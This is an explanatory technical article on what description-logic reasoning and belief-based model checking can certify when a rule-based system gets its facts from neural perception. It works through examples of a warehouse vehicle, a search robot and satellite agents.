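# What formal logical verification of rule-based systems can certify when their inputs come from learned perception

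## Rule bases, description logic and learned perception

A rule-based system is a program that draws conclusions by applying hand-written rules to a collection of facts. For example, given the rule that every person is protected and the fact that a certain object is a person, the program concludes that the object is protected. People can read and dispute such rules, and correct one without changing the rest. The facts may come from a database, a human operator, or a neural network that has learned from labelled examples to recognise things in images or other signals. When they come from a neural network, the program reasons from statements that nobody has checked.

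Separating rules from learned perception makes a system easier to update. *DeepEL* (Longato, Huitzil and Peñaloza, 2026) gives the example of the Red List of threatened species, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature revises every year. A network that predicts the danger category directly from a photograph needs retraining after each revision. If the network only identifies the species and rules assign the category, only the rules need editing.

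A reasoner, a program that carries out logical inference, can prove that the rules do not conflict and that a conclusion follows from given facts. But Longato and colleagues point out that deep learning models come with no guarantee that a classification is correct. The reasoner therefore sometimes draws conclusions from false facts supplied by the network.

### The language of the rules

Description logics are formal languages for stating how classes of things and relations between things are connected. Most of them are decidable fragments of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Decidable means that some algorithm always stops and correctly answers whether a statement follows from a set of others. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) traces the first such languages to the mid-1980s. Description logics now underpin OWL, the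 World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for formal vocabularies.

Designing a description logic involves a trade-off between what it can express and how long reasoning takes. The logic EL⊥ restricts what can be stated to keep reasoning fast. It adds the symbol ⊥ to EL, a small logic that is expressive enough for SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology. Baader, Brandt and Lutz (2005) proved in *Pushing the EL Envelope* that reasoning in a larger language containing EL⊥ takes time polynomial in the size of the rule base, and that adding just "or" to EL raises the worst case to exponential time.

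EL⊥ has names for individuals, for classes and for relations (the literature calls classes "concepts" and relations "roles"). From these it builds compound classes according to one line of grammar, in which A is any class name and r any relation name:

C ::= A | ⊤ | ⊥ | C ⊓ C | ∃r.C

Here ⊤ is the class of everything and ⊥ is the class with no members. The conjunction C ⊓ D contains the things that belong to both C and D. The existential restriction ∃r.C contains the things that stand in relation r to at least one member of C, so ∃on.Path is the class of things on some path. An inclusion axiom C ⊑ D means that every C is a D.

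A knowledge base consists of a TBox, which is a finite set of inclusion axioms, and an ABox, which is a finite set of facts about particular individuals, such as Person(o) or on(o,p). *An Introduction to Description Logic*, by Baader, Horrocks and colleagues, compares the TBox to the schema of a database and the ABox to the database's contents.

Take a driverless vehicle that carries goods along the paths of a warehouse. It has a camera, and its TBox consists of five axioms:

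- Person ⊑ Protected: every person is protected.
- Protected ⊓ ∃on.Path ⊑ StopFor: the vehicle stops for any protected thing on a path.
- Litter ⊑ DriveOver: the vehicle drives over litter.
- Person ⊓ Litter ⊑ ⊥: nothing is both a person and litter.
- StopFor ⊓ DriveOver ⊑ ⊥: nothing belongs both to the things to stop for and to the things to drive over.

Real rule bases run to thousands of axioms, but these five are enough to show the difficulty.

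### Models, consistency and entailment

What makes proofs about such axioms possible is an exact account of what they mean. An interpretation I consists of a non-empty set Δ, the domain, and an assignment: each individual name gets an element of Δ, each class name a subset of Δ, and each relation name a set of pairs of elements. The compound classes then follow:

- I(⊤) = Δ and I(⊥) = ∅
- I(C ⊓ D) = I(C) ∩ I(D)
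- I(∃r.C) = the set of all x for which some y in I(C) exists with (x,y) in I(r)

An interpretation satisfies C ⊑ D if I(C) is a subset of I(D). It satisfies A(a) if I(a) is in I(A), and r(a,b) if the pair (I(a), I(b)) is in I(r). A model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that satisfies all of its axioms and facts. It is, roughly, one way the world could be if everything in the knowledge base were true. "Model" in this sense does not refer to a trained network.

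A knowledge base is consistent if it has at least one model, and it entails a statement if the statement holds in all of its models. An inconsistent knowledge base has no models, so it trivially entails every statement. An inconsistent rule base for the vehicle would entail both StopFor(o) and DriveOver(o) for every object o, making it useless for choosing between them.

Contradictions in EL require the symbol ⊥. Without it, every axiom and fact is true in a model with a single element that belongs to every class and stands in every relation to itself. *Reasoning with Contextual Knowledge and Influence Diagrams* (2020) likewise notes that without negation, every EL TBox has a model. The warehouse TBox can therefore expose a conflict only through its last two axioms.

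A knowledge base usually has many models because it leaves most facts unspecified. Description logics make the open-world assumption, under which anything the knowledge base does not state is unknown rather than false. Krötzsch and colleagues illustrate this with a knowledge base in which Julia has at least three children but only one, John, is named. The knowledge base is consistent because the other two children may exist without being named, though a beginner would expect a contradiction.

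Entailment is also monotonic, so adding statements never removes a conclusion. If a false fact leads to a wrong conclusion, adding the true fact will not remove that conclusion. The knowledge base will either entail both the wrong conclusion and the correct one or become inconsistent.

### The vehicle with true facts

A person, o, stands on the path p. The true ABox, that is, the facts that hold in the world, is {Person(o), on(o,p), Path(p)}.

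A standard way to compute what follows is the completion algorithm, which Longato and colleagues set out for EL⊥. It first splits long axioms into short ones with the help of new names. The second axiom becomes ∃on.Path ⊑ OnPath together with Protected ⊓ OnPath ⊑ StopFor. Then it starts from the given facts and adds consequences until nothing new appears:

1. Person(o) and Person ⊑ Protected give Protected(o).
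2. on(o,p) and Path(p) give (∃on.Path)(o).
3. ∃on.Path ⊑ OnPath gives OnPath(o).
4. Protected(o), OnPath(o) and Protected ⊓ OnPath ⊑ StopFor give StopFor(o).

The algorithm ends there without having put any individual into ⊥, so the knowledge base is consistent. For questions of this kind, the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that on a consistent knowledge base it derives a fact A(a) exactly when the knowledge base entails it. The vehicle stops because the algorithm has derived StopFor(o), which therefore holds in every world where the five axioms and the three facts hold.

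### What a perception component reports

In the warehouse, facts such as Person(o) come from the vehicle's perception component, typically an object detector. This is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with a box around a region of the image, a class label and a score between 0 and 1. Further software turns this list into an ABox, called the perceived ABox. It might write Person(o) if the label "person" has a score above some threshold, and on(o,p) if the box overlaps the part of the image that shows the path. In the plain setting, the perceived ABox does not include the scores, so the reasoner cannot distinguish a label that barely passed the threshold from one that passed easily.

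Longato and colleagues warn against reading a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance that the label is right, because the scores for the different classes need not add up to 1, and even when they do, no theory justifies treating them as probabilities. Calibration, the agreement between scores and actual frequencies, has to be checked on data. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida add in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) that for object detectors the disagreement can vary with the position and size of the bounding box.

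The perceived ABox can differ from the true one in three basic ways. The detector can give an object the wrong label, miss an object that is there, or report one where there is only background.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detector errors, provides the usual finer scheme. It compares each detection with the ground truth, meaning the boxes and labels that human annotators have put on a set of test images. It measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A detection whose overlap with a real object of another class is at least 0.5 is a classification error. A detection whose overlap with every real object is below 0.1 is a background error. A real object that no detection accounts for is a miss.

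The scheme also includes three more types of error, which are misplaced boxes, boxes both misplaced and mislabelled, and duplicates. A misplaced box matters to the vehicle because it can make on(o,p) false or cause it to be omitted. A duplicate is mostly harmless to the logic, since description logics allow two names to refer to the same thing.

The definitions are still in use. Adeniji et al. (2026) apply them to a detector for blood smears in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), most false detections involve a real object that the detector has put in the wrong place or given the wrong label.

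### Why the errors come as rates

Finding any of these kinds of error requires the ground truth, which a vehicle in operation does not have. Engineers therefore run the detector on annotated images and count its correct and false detections. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of correct detections and FP the number of false ones. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP divided by the number of annotated objects.

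The same measures apply to conclusions drawn by rules. In an experiment by Longato and colleagues, networks read attributes such as "hunter" and "eats meat" from image data on 7,465 animals, and EL axioms then sorted the animals into carnivores and others. Precision for carnivores was 0.936, so about one in sixteen of the animals the system classified as carnivores were not carnivores.

A rate of this sort describes a collection of images and does not identify which detections are wrong. Nakaya and colleagues tried to identify individual errors by training an estimator to predict, for each predicted box, which kind of error a small detector had made. They tested on 375 annotated images whether the detector's internal features improved these predictions. The features helped with invented objects in all 16 test conditions, but with wrong labels in only two. The estimator is also learned and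 makes errors of its own, and because it works only on predicted boxes, it cannot flag a person the detector missed.

The axioms cannot supply the error rate, because a name such as Person has no built-in meaning for the reasoner. Krötzsch and colleagues stress that the logic contains no information about a name beyond what the axioms state. Replacing Person with A and Litter with B throughout leaves every proof valid. How often this camera, in this light, mistakes a crouching worker in a grey jacket for a heap of packaging depends on pixels and network weights, and the TBox has no terms for either. The TBox has models in which o is a person and models in which o is litter, but it assigns no frequencies to them.

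One could add an axiom about the camera, such as ReportedPerson ⊑ Person, which states that whatever the camera reports as a person is a person. The reasoner would accept it, but the axiom is a claim about a physical device, and only testing the device can show whether it is true. Testing will show that the axiom holds most of the time but not always, so as a universal statement it is false. There is also little hope of defining "person" in terms of pixels and proving that the network meets the definition, because people use learned perception largely for properties that nobody can fully define in formal terms.

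### The vehicle with a wrong label

The person is still on the path, but this time the detector labels them as litter. This changes one of the three facts in the perceived ABox, which is now {Litter(o), on(o,p), Path(p)}.

The algorithm runs as before. From Litter(o) and Litter ⊑ DriveOver it derives DriveOver(o). It also derives OnPath(o), but Protected(o) never appears, so the stopping rule has nothing to work on. No individual ends up in ⊥. To confirm that the knowledge base is consistent it is enough to exhibit a model:

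| Name | What the model assigns to it |
|---|---|
| Domain | {o, p} |
| Litter, DriveOver | {o} |
| Path | {p} |
| on | {(o, p)} |
| Person, Protected, StopFor | no members |

All five axioms hold here. The first two hold because nothing is a person and nothing is protected. The two disjointness axioms hold because o is in only one class of each pair. They were the safeguards against contradiction, but because o is classified as litter, Person ⊓ Litter ⊑ ⊥ now rules out the correct classification of o as a person in every model of the knowledge base. The axiom would have exposed the mistake only if another source had also reported Person(o).

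So the vehicle drives over a person even though the rules are free of conflict, every inference is valid, and DriveOver(o) follows from the facts the reasoner received. The cause is an undetected error, which is a false or missing perceived fact that leaves the knowledge base consistent.

The error is subtler when perception misses a person. The perceived ABox shrinks to {Path(p)}, from which no StopFor or DriveOver fact follows. Under the open-world assumption, the knowledge base leaves open whether somebody is on the path. If the control software drives on whenever it finds no StopFor fact, it treats a person who isn't in the ABox as absent from the path, which no axiom justifies. If perception instead mistakes a shadow for a person q on the path, StopFor(q) follows and the vehicle stops unnecessarily, which is more often an annoyance than a danger.

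People who work on these logics know about this limitation. In *Introducing DeepEL* (2026), Longato, Huitzil and Peñaloza state that the formal guarantees presuppose correct knowledge. They consider this assumption reasonable for the general axioms but much less clearly so for facts about individuals, which may rest on imperfect perception. For example, a diagnosis of jaundice depends on how someone sees the colour of a patient's skin. The proof that the vehicle stops for people on its path and the proof that it should drive over o are both correct, but what they guarantee about a vehicle that gets its facts from a camera depends on whether those facts are correct.

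## What description-logic proofs establish about the rules

Some proofs need no facts from the camera. A reasoner can prove from the five warehouse axioms alone that the vehicle stops for every person on a path, written Person ⊓ ∃on.Path ⊑ StopFor. This inclusion holds wherever the axioms hold, even if the detector mistakes a worker for litter. Proofs about the TBox are therefore the firmest results for a system like the vehicle, but they are easy to overrate because "the rules are verified" can mean several different things.

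### Completion without facts

The completion algorithm that derived StopFor(o) from an ABox also runs on a TBox by itself. In the version that Baader and colleagues gave in *Pushing the EL Envelope*, it keeps a set S(C) for each class name C, which collects the classes that contain every C. At the start, S(C) holds only C and ⊤. For each relation r it also keeps a set R(r) of pairs, initially empty, in which (C,D) records that every C stands in relation r to some D. For EL⊥, five rules enlarge these sets:

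1. If C′ is in S(C) and C′ ⊑ D is an axiom, add D to S(C).
2. If C₁ and C₂ are in S(C) and C₁ ⊓ C₂ ⊑ D is an axiom, add D to S(C).
3. If C′ is in S(C) and C′ ⊑ ∃r.D is an axiom, add (C,D) to R(r).
4. If (C,D) is in R(r), D′ is in S(D) and ∃r.D′ ⊑ E is an axiom, add E to S(C).
5. If (C,D) is in R(r) and ⊥ is in S(D), add ⊥ to S(C).

On the warehouse TBox, rule 1 adds Protected to S(Person) and DriveOver to S(Litter), and then no further rule applies. The inclusion about people on paths takes longer to prove because it concerns a compound class. The engineer first names that class, say PathPerson, using the axioms PathPerson ⊑ Person and PathPerson ⊑ ∃on.Path. Rule 1 then adds Person and Protected to S(PathPerson), and rule 3 adds (PathPerson, Path) to R(on). Rule 4 uses that pair and ∃on.Path ⊑ OnPath to add OnPath to S(PathPerson). Finally, rule 2 uses Protected ⊓ OnPath ⊑ StopFor to add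 StopFor, which completes the proof.

Rule 5 matters when axioms require things to exist. Suppose the warehouse tests its vehicles with crash dummies. One engineer writes Dummy ⊑ Person so that the vehicle treats dummies as people. Another writes Dummy ⊑ Litter because dummies are left on the floor after tests. Since nothing is both a person and litter, rule 2 puts ⊥ into S(Dummy), which means no dummy can exist. If the TBox also contains TestLane ⊑ ∃contains.Dummy, rule 5 puts ⊥ into S(TestLane), so no test lane can exist either.

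The algorithm always stops because every step adds an entry and the number of possible entries is finite. Counting the auxiliary name OnPath, the original warehouse TBox has seven class names, which allow at most 136 entries. This maximum grows polynomially with the size of the rule base.

If the algorithm stops without deriving an inclusion, that inclusion does not follow from the axioms. Baader and colleagues prove this property, completeness, by turning the finished sets into a counterexample. S(Litter) ends up as {Litter, ⊤, DriveOver}, so a world with a single object that belongs to Litter and DriveOver and to no other named class satisfies every axiom. That object is litter the vehicle does not stop for, so Litter ⊑ StopFor does not follow.

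### Tableau reasoning

EL⊥ has no "or" and no general "not". The logic ALC adds both, written C ⊔ D and ¬C, along with ∀r.C, the class of things that stand in relation r only to members of C. The tableau algorithm is the usual method for such logics. *An Overview of Tableau Algorithms for Description Logics* (Baader and Sattler, 2000) traces its success over the preceding decade, and a later course text, *Classical Algorithms for Reasoning and Explanation in Description Logics*, still describes tableau procedures as the most popular kind.

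To find out whether a fact follows, a tableau algorithm adds the negation of the fact and tries to build a model of the result. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the fact follows.

Suppose the detector can also report an unspecified obstacle, and the TBox contains Obstacle ⊑ Person ⊔ Litter. The ABox is {Obstacle(o), on(o,p), Path(p)}. To test whether StopFor(o) follows, the algorithm adds ¬StopFor(o) and splits into two branches.

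In the branch with Person(o), the algorithm adds Protected(o). The stopping axiom then leaves three alternatives: o is not protected, nothing that o is on is a path, or the vehicle stops for o. The first contradicts Protected(o), the second contradicts Path(p), and the third contradicts the added negation, so this branch fails. In the branch with Litter(o), the algorithm adds DriveOver(o) and finds no contradiction. It has found a model in which the vehicle does not stop for o, so StopFor(o) does not follow.

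If a motion sensor reports Moving(o) and we add the axiom Litter ⊓ Moving ⊑ ⊥, the litter branch also fails and StopFor(o) follows, even though no component has reported a person.

On its own, the method can run forever. Given one worker and the axiom Worker ⊑ ∃reportsTo.Worker (every worker reports to some worker), it adds a second worker for the first to report to, then a third, and so on. Lecture slides from the University of Manchester use an axiom of the same form to introduce blocking, which prevents this by not expanding an individual whose classes repeat those of an earlier one. With blocking, the method always stops, and it finds a model exactly when one exists.

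### What the reasoning costs

Reasoning takes polynomial time in EL⊥ but is ExpTime-complete in ALC, which means that it can be done in exponential time, but no algorithm can avoid exponential time on all inputs. Baader and colleagues showed that adding either negation of class names or "at least two" to EL is enough to lose the polynomial bound.

Reasoning in SROIQ, the logic behind OWL 2, can take far more time than in the smaller logic SHOIQ. Kazakov proved in *SRIQ and SROIQ are Harder than SHOIQ* that reasoning in SROIQ is N2ExpTime-complete. In the worst case, it takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for input of size n, on a nondeterministic machine, which can guess an answer and then check it. SHOIQ needs only singly exponential time on such a machine.

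The increase comes from axioms that chain relations. One example is on ∘ partOf ⊑ on, which means that whatever is on a part of a path is on the path. Kazakov uses n axioms of the form vᵢ ∘ vᵢ ⊑ vᵢ₊₁, each of which doubles the length of the chain, so thirty axioms describe a chain of over a billion steps. Chains do not cause this increase in EL++, the larger polynomial language of Baader and colleagues, but they do when combined with negation, "or" and "only".

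Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to ordinary use. Baader and colleagues describe highly optimised reasoners that behave well in practice, even for logics in which reasoning is exponential in the worst case. Timing also matters for the vehicle, because checks on the TBox can run overnight before a release, but the vehicle has to query its ABox again whenever the camera delivers a new image.

### Rules that join several objects

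Description logics restrict how a statement can connect objects. Suppose the vehicle should stop for a cart if the person who pushes it is on the same path:

Cart(y) ∧ pushes(x,y) ∧ on(x,p) ∧ on(y,p) ∧ Path(p) → StopFor(y)

The rule's variables x, y and p form a triangle. Compound classes in ALC branch like a tree and cannot require two branches to end at the same path. The Semantic Web Rule Language allows such rules alongside OWL axioms, but the combination is undecidable, as Krötzsch, Rudolph and Hitzler (2008) note in *ELP*.

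The cause is that axioms can require endless numbers of things that have no names. Let ⊤ ⊑ ∃right.⊤ and ⊤ ⊑ ∃up.⊤ require that everything has something to its right and something above it. With description logic axioms alone, these unnamed things can form a tree, and blocking cuts the tree off where it repeats. Then add one rule:

up(x,y) ∧ right(y,z) ∧ right(x,u) → up(u,z)

This closes every square, so every model contains an infinite grid. Further ALC axioms can require each point to carry one of a finite set of tiles, with matching edges between neighbours. Whether a given set of tiles can cover an infinite grid is undecidable. A program that decided consistency for all such knowledge bases would solve this tiling problem, so no such program exists.

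DL-safe rules restore decidability by restricting variables to individuals named in the knowledge base. With 20 named individuals, the cart rule has 20³ = 8,000 variable-free instances, which the reasoner can handle as ordinary statements about those individuals.

When rules apply only to named individuals, some conclusions can no longer be derived. Krötzsch, Rudolph and Hitzler give the example of two diners who each order a Thai curry. Sebastian is allergic to nuts, and his curry contains peanut oil, which is named in the knowledge base. The reasoner derives that he dislikes his dish and is unhappy. Markus is a vegetarian, and the axioms imply that his curry contains some fish product, but that product has no name. The rule that infers dislike of a dish from dislike of an ingredient requires a named ingredient, so the reasoner cannot derive the same conclusions about Markus.

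In the warehouse, the ABox contains names only for what the detector has found. An axiom such as MovingForklift ⊑ ∃drivenBy.Person implies that a moving forklift has a driver even if the detector missed that person. But a DL-safe rule about drivers does not apply to that driver, because the missed person has no name in the ABox.

### Three claims about conflict

A report that "the rules do not conflict" could mean any of three things:

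- The TBox has a model.
- Every class can have members.
- No ABox that perception could report, and that is consistent with the rules, triggers two conflicting commands.

Having a model is a very weak property. A world that contains a single thing belonging to no named class satisfies all five warehouse axioms, because none of them applies to that thing. It also satisfies the TBox with the crash dummies, even though that TBox rules out test lanes.

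Checking that every class can have members detects the dummies. The completion algorithm does this in one run, because a class can have members exactly when its set does not contain ⊥. The original TBox passes this check. But the check tests classes one at a time, so it can miss conflicts between commands, which arise from combinations of facts.

The claim about commands is the one that matters to people in the warehouse, and it needs a different kind of check. *Query and Predicate Emptiness in Ontology-Based Data Access* (Baader, Bienvenu and colleagues, 2016) defines the notion required, query emptiness. Let Σ be the set of names that perception can use, here on, Person, Litter and Path. A certain answer to a query is an individual for which the query holds in every model of the TBox and ABox. A query is empty for Σ given a TBox if it has no certain answer over any ABox that uses only names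 from Σ and is satisfiable together with the TBox. To look for conflicts, the engineer adds StopFor ⊓ DriveOver ⊑ Conflict to the TBox and tests whether the query Conflict(x) is empty for Σ.

### Conflicts ruled out by decree

The query is empty on the full warehouse TBox, but this result is worthless because the fifth axiom, StopFor ⊓ DriveOver ⊑ ⊥, guarantees it. That axiom makes any ABox that triggers both commands unsatisfiable, and the definition counts only satisfiable ABoxes. To test whether the other axioms conflict, the check has to run without the fifth.

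Without the fifth axiom, the original rules still pass. Perception cannot output DriveOver or StopFor directly. DriveOver(a) can be derived only from Litter(a), and StopFor(a) only from Protected(a), which requires Person(a). A conflict would therefore require both Person(a) and Litter(a), and the fourth axiom makes any such ABox inconsistent. This is a substantive result about the rules because it depends on how they work together.

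The operator now adds Dog to the perception vocabulary and Dog ⊑ Protected to the TBox, but forgets to make Dog disjoint from Litter. The ABox {Dog(o), Litter(o), on(o,p), Path(p)} is consistent with the remaining axioms. Together they entail Protected(o), OnPath(o) and StopFor(o), but also DriveOver(o), and hence Conflict(o).

The weaker checks do not detect this defect, because the enlarged TBox has a model and every class can have members even with the fifth axiom included. The check for conflicting commands also fails to detect it if the fifth axiom is included. In operation, the same four facts would then make the knowledge base inconsistent, leaving the vehicle with no usable conclusion about what to do.

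With the fifth axiom restored, the TBox also entails that a dog on a path cannot be litter, but it still allows a dog elsewhere to be litter. This is an unintended consequence of an axiom about commands. The better repair is to add Dog ⊓ Litter ⊑ ⊥, or Protected ⊓ Litter ⊑ ⊥, which also covers any protected class added later. With either addition, the conflict query is empty again without the fifth axiom.

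A witness such as the four facts about the dog shows that the rules permit a conflict, but not that one will occur. If the detector gives every object exactly one label, Dog(o) and Litter(o) never appear together. They may well appear together once a second camera adds facts to the ABox, and the engineers then need to know what the rules imply.

The result also depends on what counts as a conflict. Conflict(x) covers only two commands about the same object. If a person and some litter lie on the same path, the rules yield StopFor for the person and DriveOver for the litter, and the vehicle cannot do both. To find this case, the engineer needs a conjunctive query, which joins conditions over several variables, to check whether there is an x with StopFor(x) and a y with DriveOver(y). That query is not empty even for the original TBox. The rules therefore need another provision, such as giving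 priority to stopping, and the check on single objects does not reveal that need.

### Why the emptiness check is harder

For plain EL, Baader, Bienvenu and colleagues show that if any ABox triggers the query, so does the ABox that has a single individual a and contains every fact about a that the vocabulary allows: Person(a), Litter(a), Path(a) and on(a,a). The algorithm therefore has to check only that ABox. This method fails with disjointness axioms because they can make the ABox inconsistent, as the fourth warehouse axiom does. The algorithm then has to search through tree-shaped ABoxes, and its running time rises from polynomial to exponential.

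| Logic | Does a given ABox yield this fact? | Does any consistent ABox yield it? |
|---|---|---|
| EL | polynomial | polynomial |
| EL⊥ | polynomial | exponential |
| ALC | exponential | nondeterministic exponential |
| ALCF | exponential | undecidable |

ALCF is ALC with functional relations, which link each thing to at most one other. SROIQ can express everything in ALCF, so the check is also undecidable for full OWL 2. A company that writes its rules in full OWL 2 may therefore be able to check any particular ABox but have no general method for proving that all ABoxes are free of conflict. This is a good reason to keep safety rules in a small logic.

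Emptiness checks can also find rules that never apply. Baader, Bienvenu and colleagues took SNOMED CT, which has about 370,000 class names, and a vocabulary of 8,858 class names and 16 relation names drawn from a hospital's clinical notes. With data in that vocabulary, only 16,212 names could ever apply to a particular individual. A safety rule can likewise be correct but never have any effect. This happens if the TBox requires the vehicle to keep extra distance from children, but the detector has no label "child" and no axiom derives that class from other labels. An engineer should therefore want Conflict(x) to be empty and StopFor(x) to be non-empty.

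### The soundness theorem as a conditional certificate

Once an ABox is involved, a proof says something about the world only through the soundness theorem. Let W be the actual warehouse, treated as an interpretation in which Person is the set of actual people, on relates actual objects to the paths they are on, and the command classes contain the objects that call for each command. Let T be the TBox, A the ABox and α the conclusion. Then:

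If W satisfies T, W satisfies A, and T and A together entail α, then W satisfies α.

The theorem holds because an entailed statement is true in every model of T and A, and W is one of those models. The theorem is thus a conditional certificate, a proof that a conclusion is correct if the axioms and the perceived facts are true. In practice a program reports the entailment, so the certificate also depends on the reasoner being correct.

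The axioms can be false. A plastic bag in a draught is both litter and moving, contrary to the axiom about the motion sensor. A dropped lithium battery is also litter, so the vehicle would drive over it under Litter ⊑ DriveOver. Both axioms pass every formal check described so far because these checks only compare the axioms with one another, so somebody who knows warehouses has to find such mistakes.

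A proof certifies its conclusion only if the statements it uses are true. The proof of StopFor(o) uses two of the original axioms and three facts, so a false label on some other object does not weaken its certificate. Axiom pinpointing techniques identify which statements a conclusion depends on. If one of those statements is false, the proof does not certify the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. For example, when the detector labels a dog as a person, the vehicle correctly stops, but the proof relies on a false fact.

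The theorems of Baader and colleagues cover the reasoning algorithm but not the programs that implement it. Even a published rule table can omit a case. The completion rules for EL⊥ that Longato and colleagues list in *DeepEL* include no counterpart to rule 5. The crash-dummy axioms and the single fact TestLane(l) are inconsistent together, because they imply both that the lane l contains a dummy and that no dummy can exist. The listed rules derive both conclusions, but no rule combines them, so the test does not detect the inconsistency. The gap does not affect the original warehouse axioms, because none of them requires anything to exist. It also may not affect the prototype in *DeepEL*, which translates the axioms into the programming language Prolog.

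An omission of this kind makes a reasoner incomplete but not unsound, since it fails to derive some consequences but everything it does derive still follows. Soundness is enough to certify a derived StopFor(o). Certifying that the knowledge base is consistent, or that nothing calls for stopping, also requires completeness. Developers can limit how much they have to trust the reasoner by having it output its derivations, which a much smaller program can check step by step.

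### When a fact is missing

Unlike a wrong label, a missed object cannot by itself lead a sound reasoner to a false conclusion. If the perceived ABox omits some true facts but contains no false ones, the full ABox entails everything the perceived one does, because entailment is monotonic.

The vehicle, however, has to do something when no StopFor fact appears. It cannot derive permission to drive from its detections using a definition such as ClearPath ≡ Path ⊓ ¬∃carries.Protected, where ≡ stands for inclusion in both directions and carries is the inverse of on. This definition makes a path clear if nothing protected is on it. No list of detections entails ClearPath(p), because every model of the list extends to another in which an unlisted person stands on p. In a medical example of the same effect from Baader, Bienvenu and colleagues, the class of diabetes patients without medication stays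 empty for every database in the given vocabulary, since a missing record of medication does not prove that the patient takes none.

A vehicle that waited for such a proof would never move. The obvious way out is to write "drive unless StopFor is derived" into the control software. This is negation by default, which treats failure to derive a statement as grounds for acting as if it were false, and it is not monotonic:

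| Perceived ABox | What the reasoner derives | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Person(o), on(o,p), Path(p) | StopFor(o) | stops |
| Path(p) | no StopFor fact | drives |

Removing true facts produced a permission, and with a person on the path, that permission is false. The reasoner worked correctly in both rows. The soundness theorem covers only what the reasoner derives, but the vehicle acted because something was not derived. This default is safe only if perception misses nothing relevant and the reasoner is complete. The certificate for StopFor(o) required neither condition.

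In description logic, an engineer can state the assumption about perception explicitly. *Polynomial Rewritings from Expressive Description Logics with Closed Predicates* (2019) works with knowledge bases in which the engineer declares some names closed, meaning that the data list all their instances, because treating all data as incomplete can leave too few certain answers. If the engineer closes the relation *on*, then {Path(p)} does entail ClearPath(p), since the ABox lists nothing on p. The permission now has a proof, but the proof assumes that the detector has found every object on every path, which is false whenever the detector misses one.

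The alternative is to require positive evidence, so that the vehicle drives only if ClearPath(p) follows from a report such as Free(p) from a laser scanner. If the report is missing, the vehicle stays stopped, which is usually the less harmful mistake. But Free(p) also comes from perception. If the scanner reports a free path because a worker's dark clothing reflects too little light, ClearPath(p) still follows by a valid proof, and the vehicle drives toward the worker.

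## Verifying decisions relative to what the system believes

The warehouse vehicle's control software receives new reports with every camera image, stores some of them, starts manoeuvres, and abandons a manoeuvre when a later report makes it pointless. Even with conflict-free rules, such a program can react wrongly when two reports arrive in an unexpected order. Some researchers therefore verify the decision program over every sequence of reports it could receive, without checking whether the reports are true.

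### Proofs about beliefs

The usual tool is a model checker. It takes a program, or a simplified description of one, and a property written in temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators such as □ ("at every future moment") and ◇ ("at some future moment") to ordinary logic. The model checker explores every state the program can reach. If some run breaks the property, it outputs that run as a counterexample. Otherwise the property holds for all runs, whereas tests cover only the runs someone tried.

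In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) applied model checking to belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that choose among hand-written plans according to their stored beliefs and goals. A belief is a statement in the program's memory, such as "thruster x is broken", and may be false. The agent sits above a conventional control system, and software between the two turns measurements such as fuel pressure into statements the agent can use.

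The natural safety property is □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens), but proving it requires a model of the physical world. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes", and paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Likewise, ◇good becomes ◇B good. The proof now concerns only what the program chooses given its beliefs. For the warehouse vehicle, one such property is that it never drives over an object it believes to be a person. The vehicle that drove over the mislabelled worker satisfies this property because its memory recorded the worker as Litter(o).

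The paraphrase is weaker than the formula. A car whose radar has failed may hold no belief about the gap ahead. It satisfies the paraphrase because it never believes that the gap is too small, but the formula requires it to believe that the gap is safe.

To cover all inputs, Dennis and colleagues first work out from the code which percepts (statements that arrive from the sensors) the agent can receive. They then replace the world with a generator that supplies arbitrary combinations of percepts, and the model checker explores every combination, including contradictory ones that a faulty sensor might well report, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. They add assumptions about the world only afterwards, as separate formulas from which a prover derives stronger conclusions. The result is a conditional certificate that covers whole runs of a program.

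### A search robot that may find nobody

In the simplest scenario, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. The model checker proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The checker also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has been in every square.

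Neither result implies that the robot finds anyone. For that, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the same square as the person.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

From these assumptions and the second result, an automatic prover derived that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

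The first assumption excludes both false sightings and misses. If the sensor reports a coat as a person, the robot records a find and leaves. If the sensor misses the person, the program adds the belief that the square is empty, and the robot moves on. The same negation by default made the warehouse vehicle drive, but here the program stores the result as a positive belief. Once the program has stored nine such beliefs, the robot leaves the person in the rubble, and both verified properties still hold.

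The second assumption matters for a similar reason. The program records its arrival in the next square before it sends the command to move, so a robot with a jammed wheel would come to believe it had visited the whole grid.

A second robot in the scenario lifts rubble. In one version, it keeps lifting until its sensors report that the person is clear. The model checker could not prove that this robot ever believes the person is free, because that report might never arrive. The model checker could prove that, once told where the person is, the robot either comes to intend to free them or believes they are already free.

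### Satellites and cars

The satellite scenario is better evidence of practical value, because the engineers had written the code without verification in mind and had already tested it in simulation and on a physical test rig. The satellites move into formation and switch fuel lines if one ruptures. Model checking found cases that the tests had missed. In one, a report of a broken thruster arrives after the satellite has aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a repaired thruster is reported broken again. The engineers added plans to handle both.

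The main result for a single satellite is that it eventually believes it is holding its position in the middle of a line. This result assumes that a request for a route always produces one, and that following the route always leads the satellite to believe it has arrived. To conclude that the satellite really is there, Dennis and colleagues must also assume that its belief about holding the position is true whenever the satellite has it. Some results need no assumption about perception because they concern only the agent's own records. For example, the agent that leads the formation never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions.

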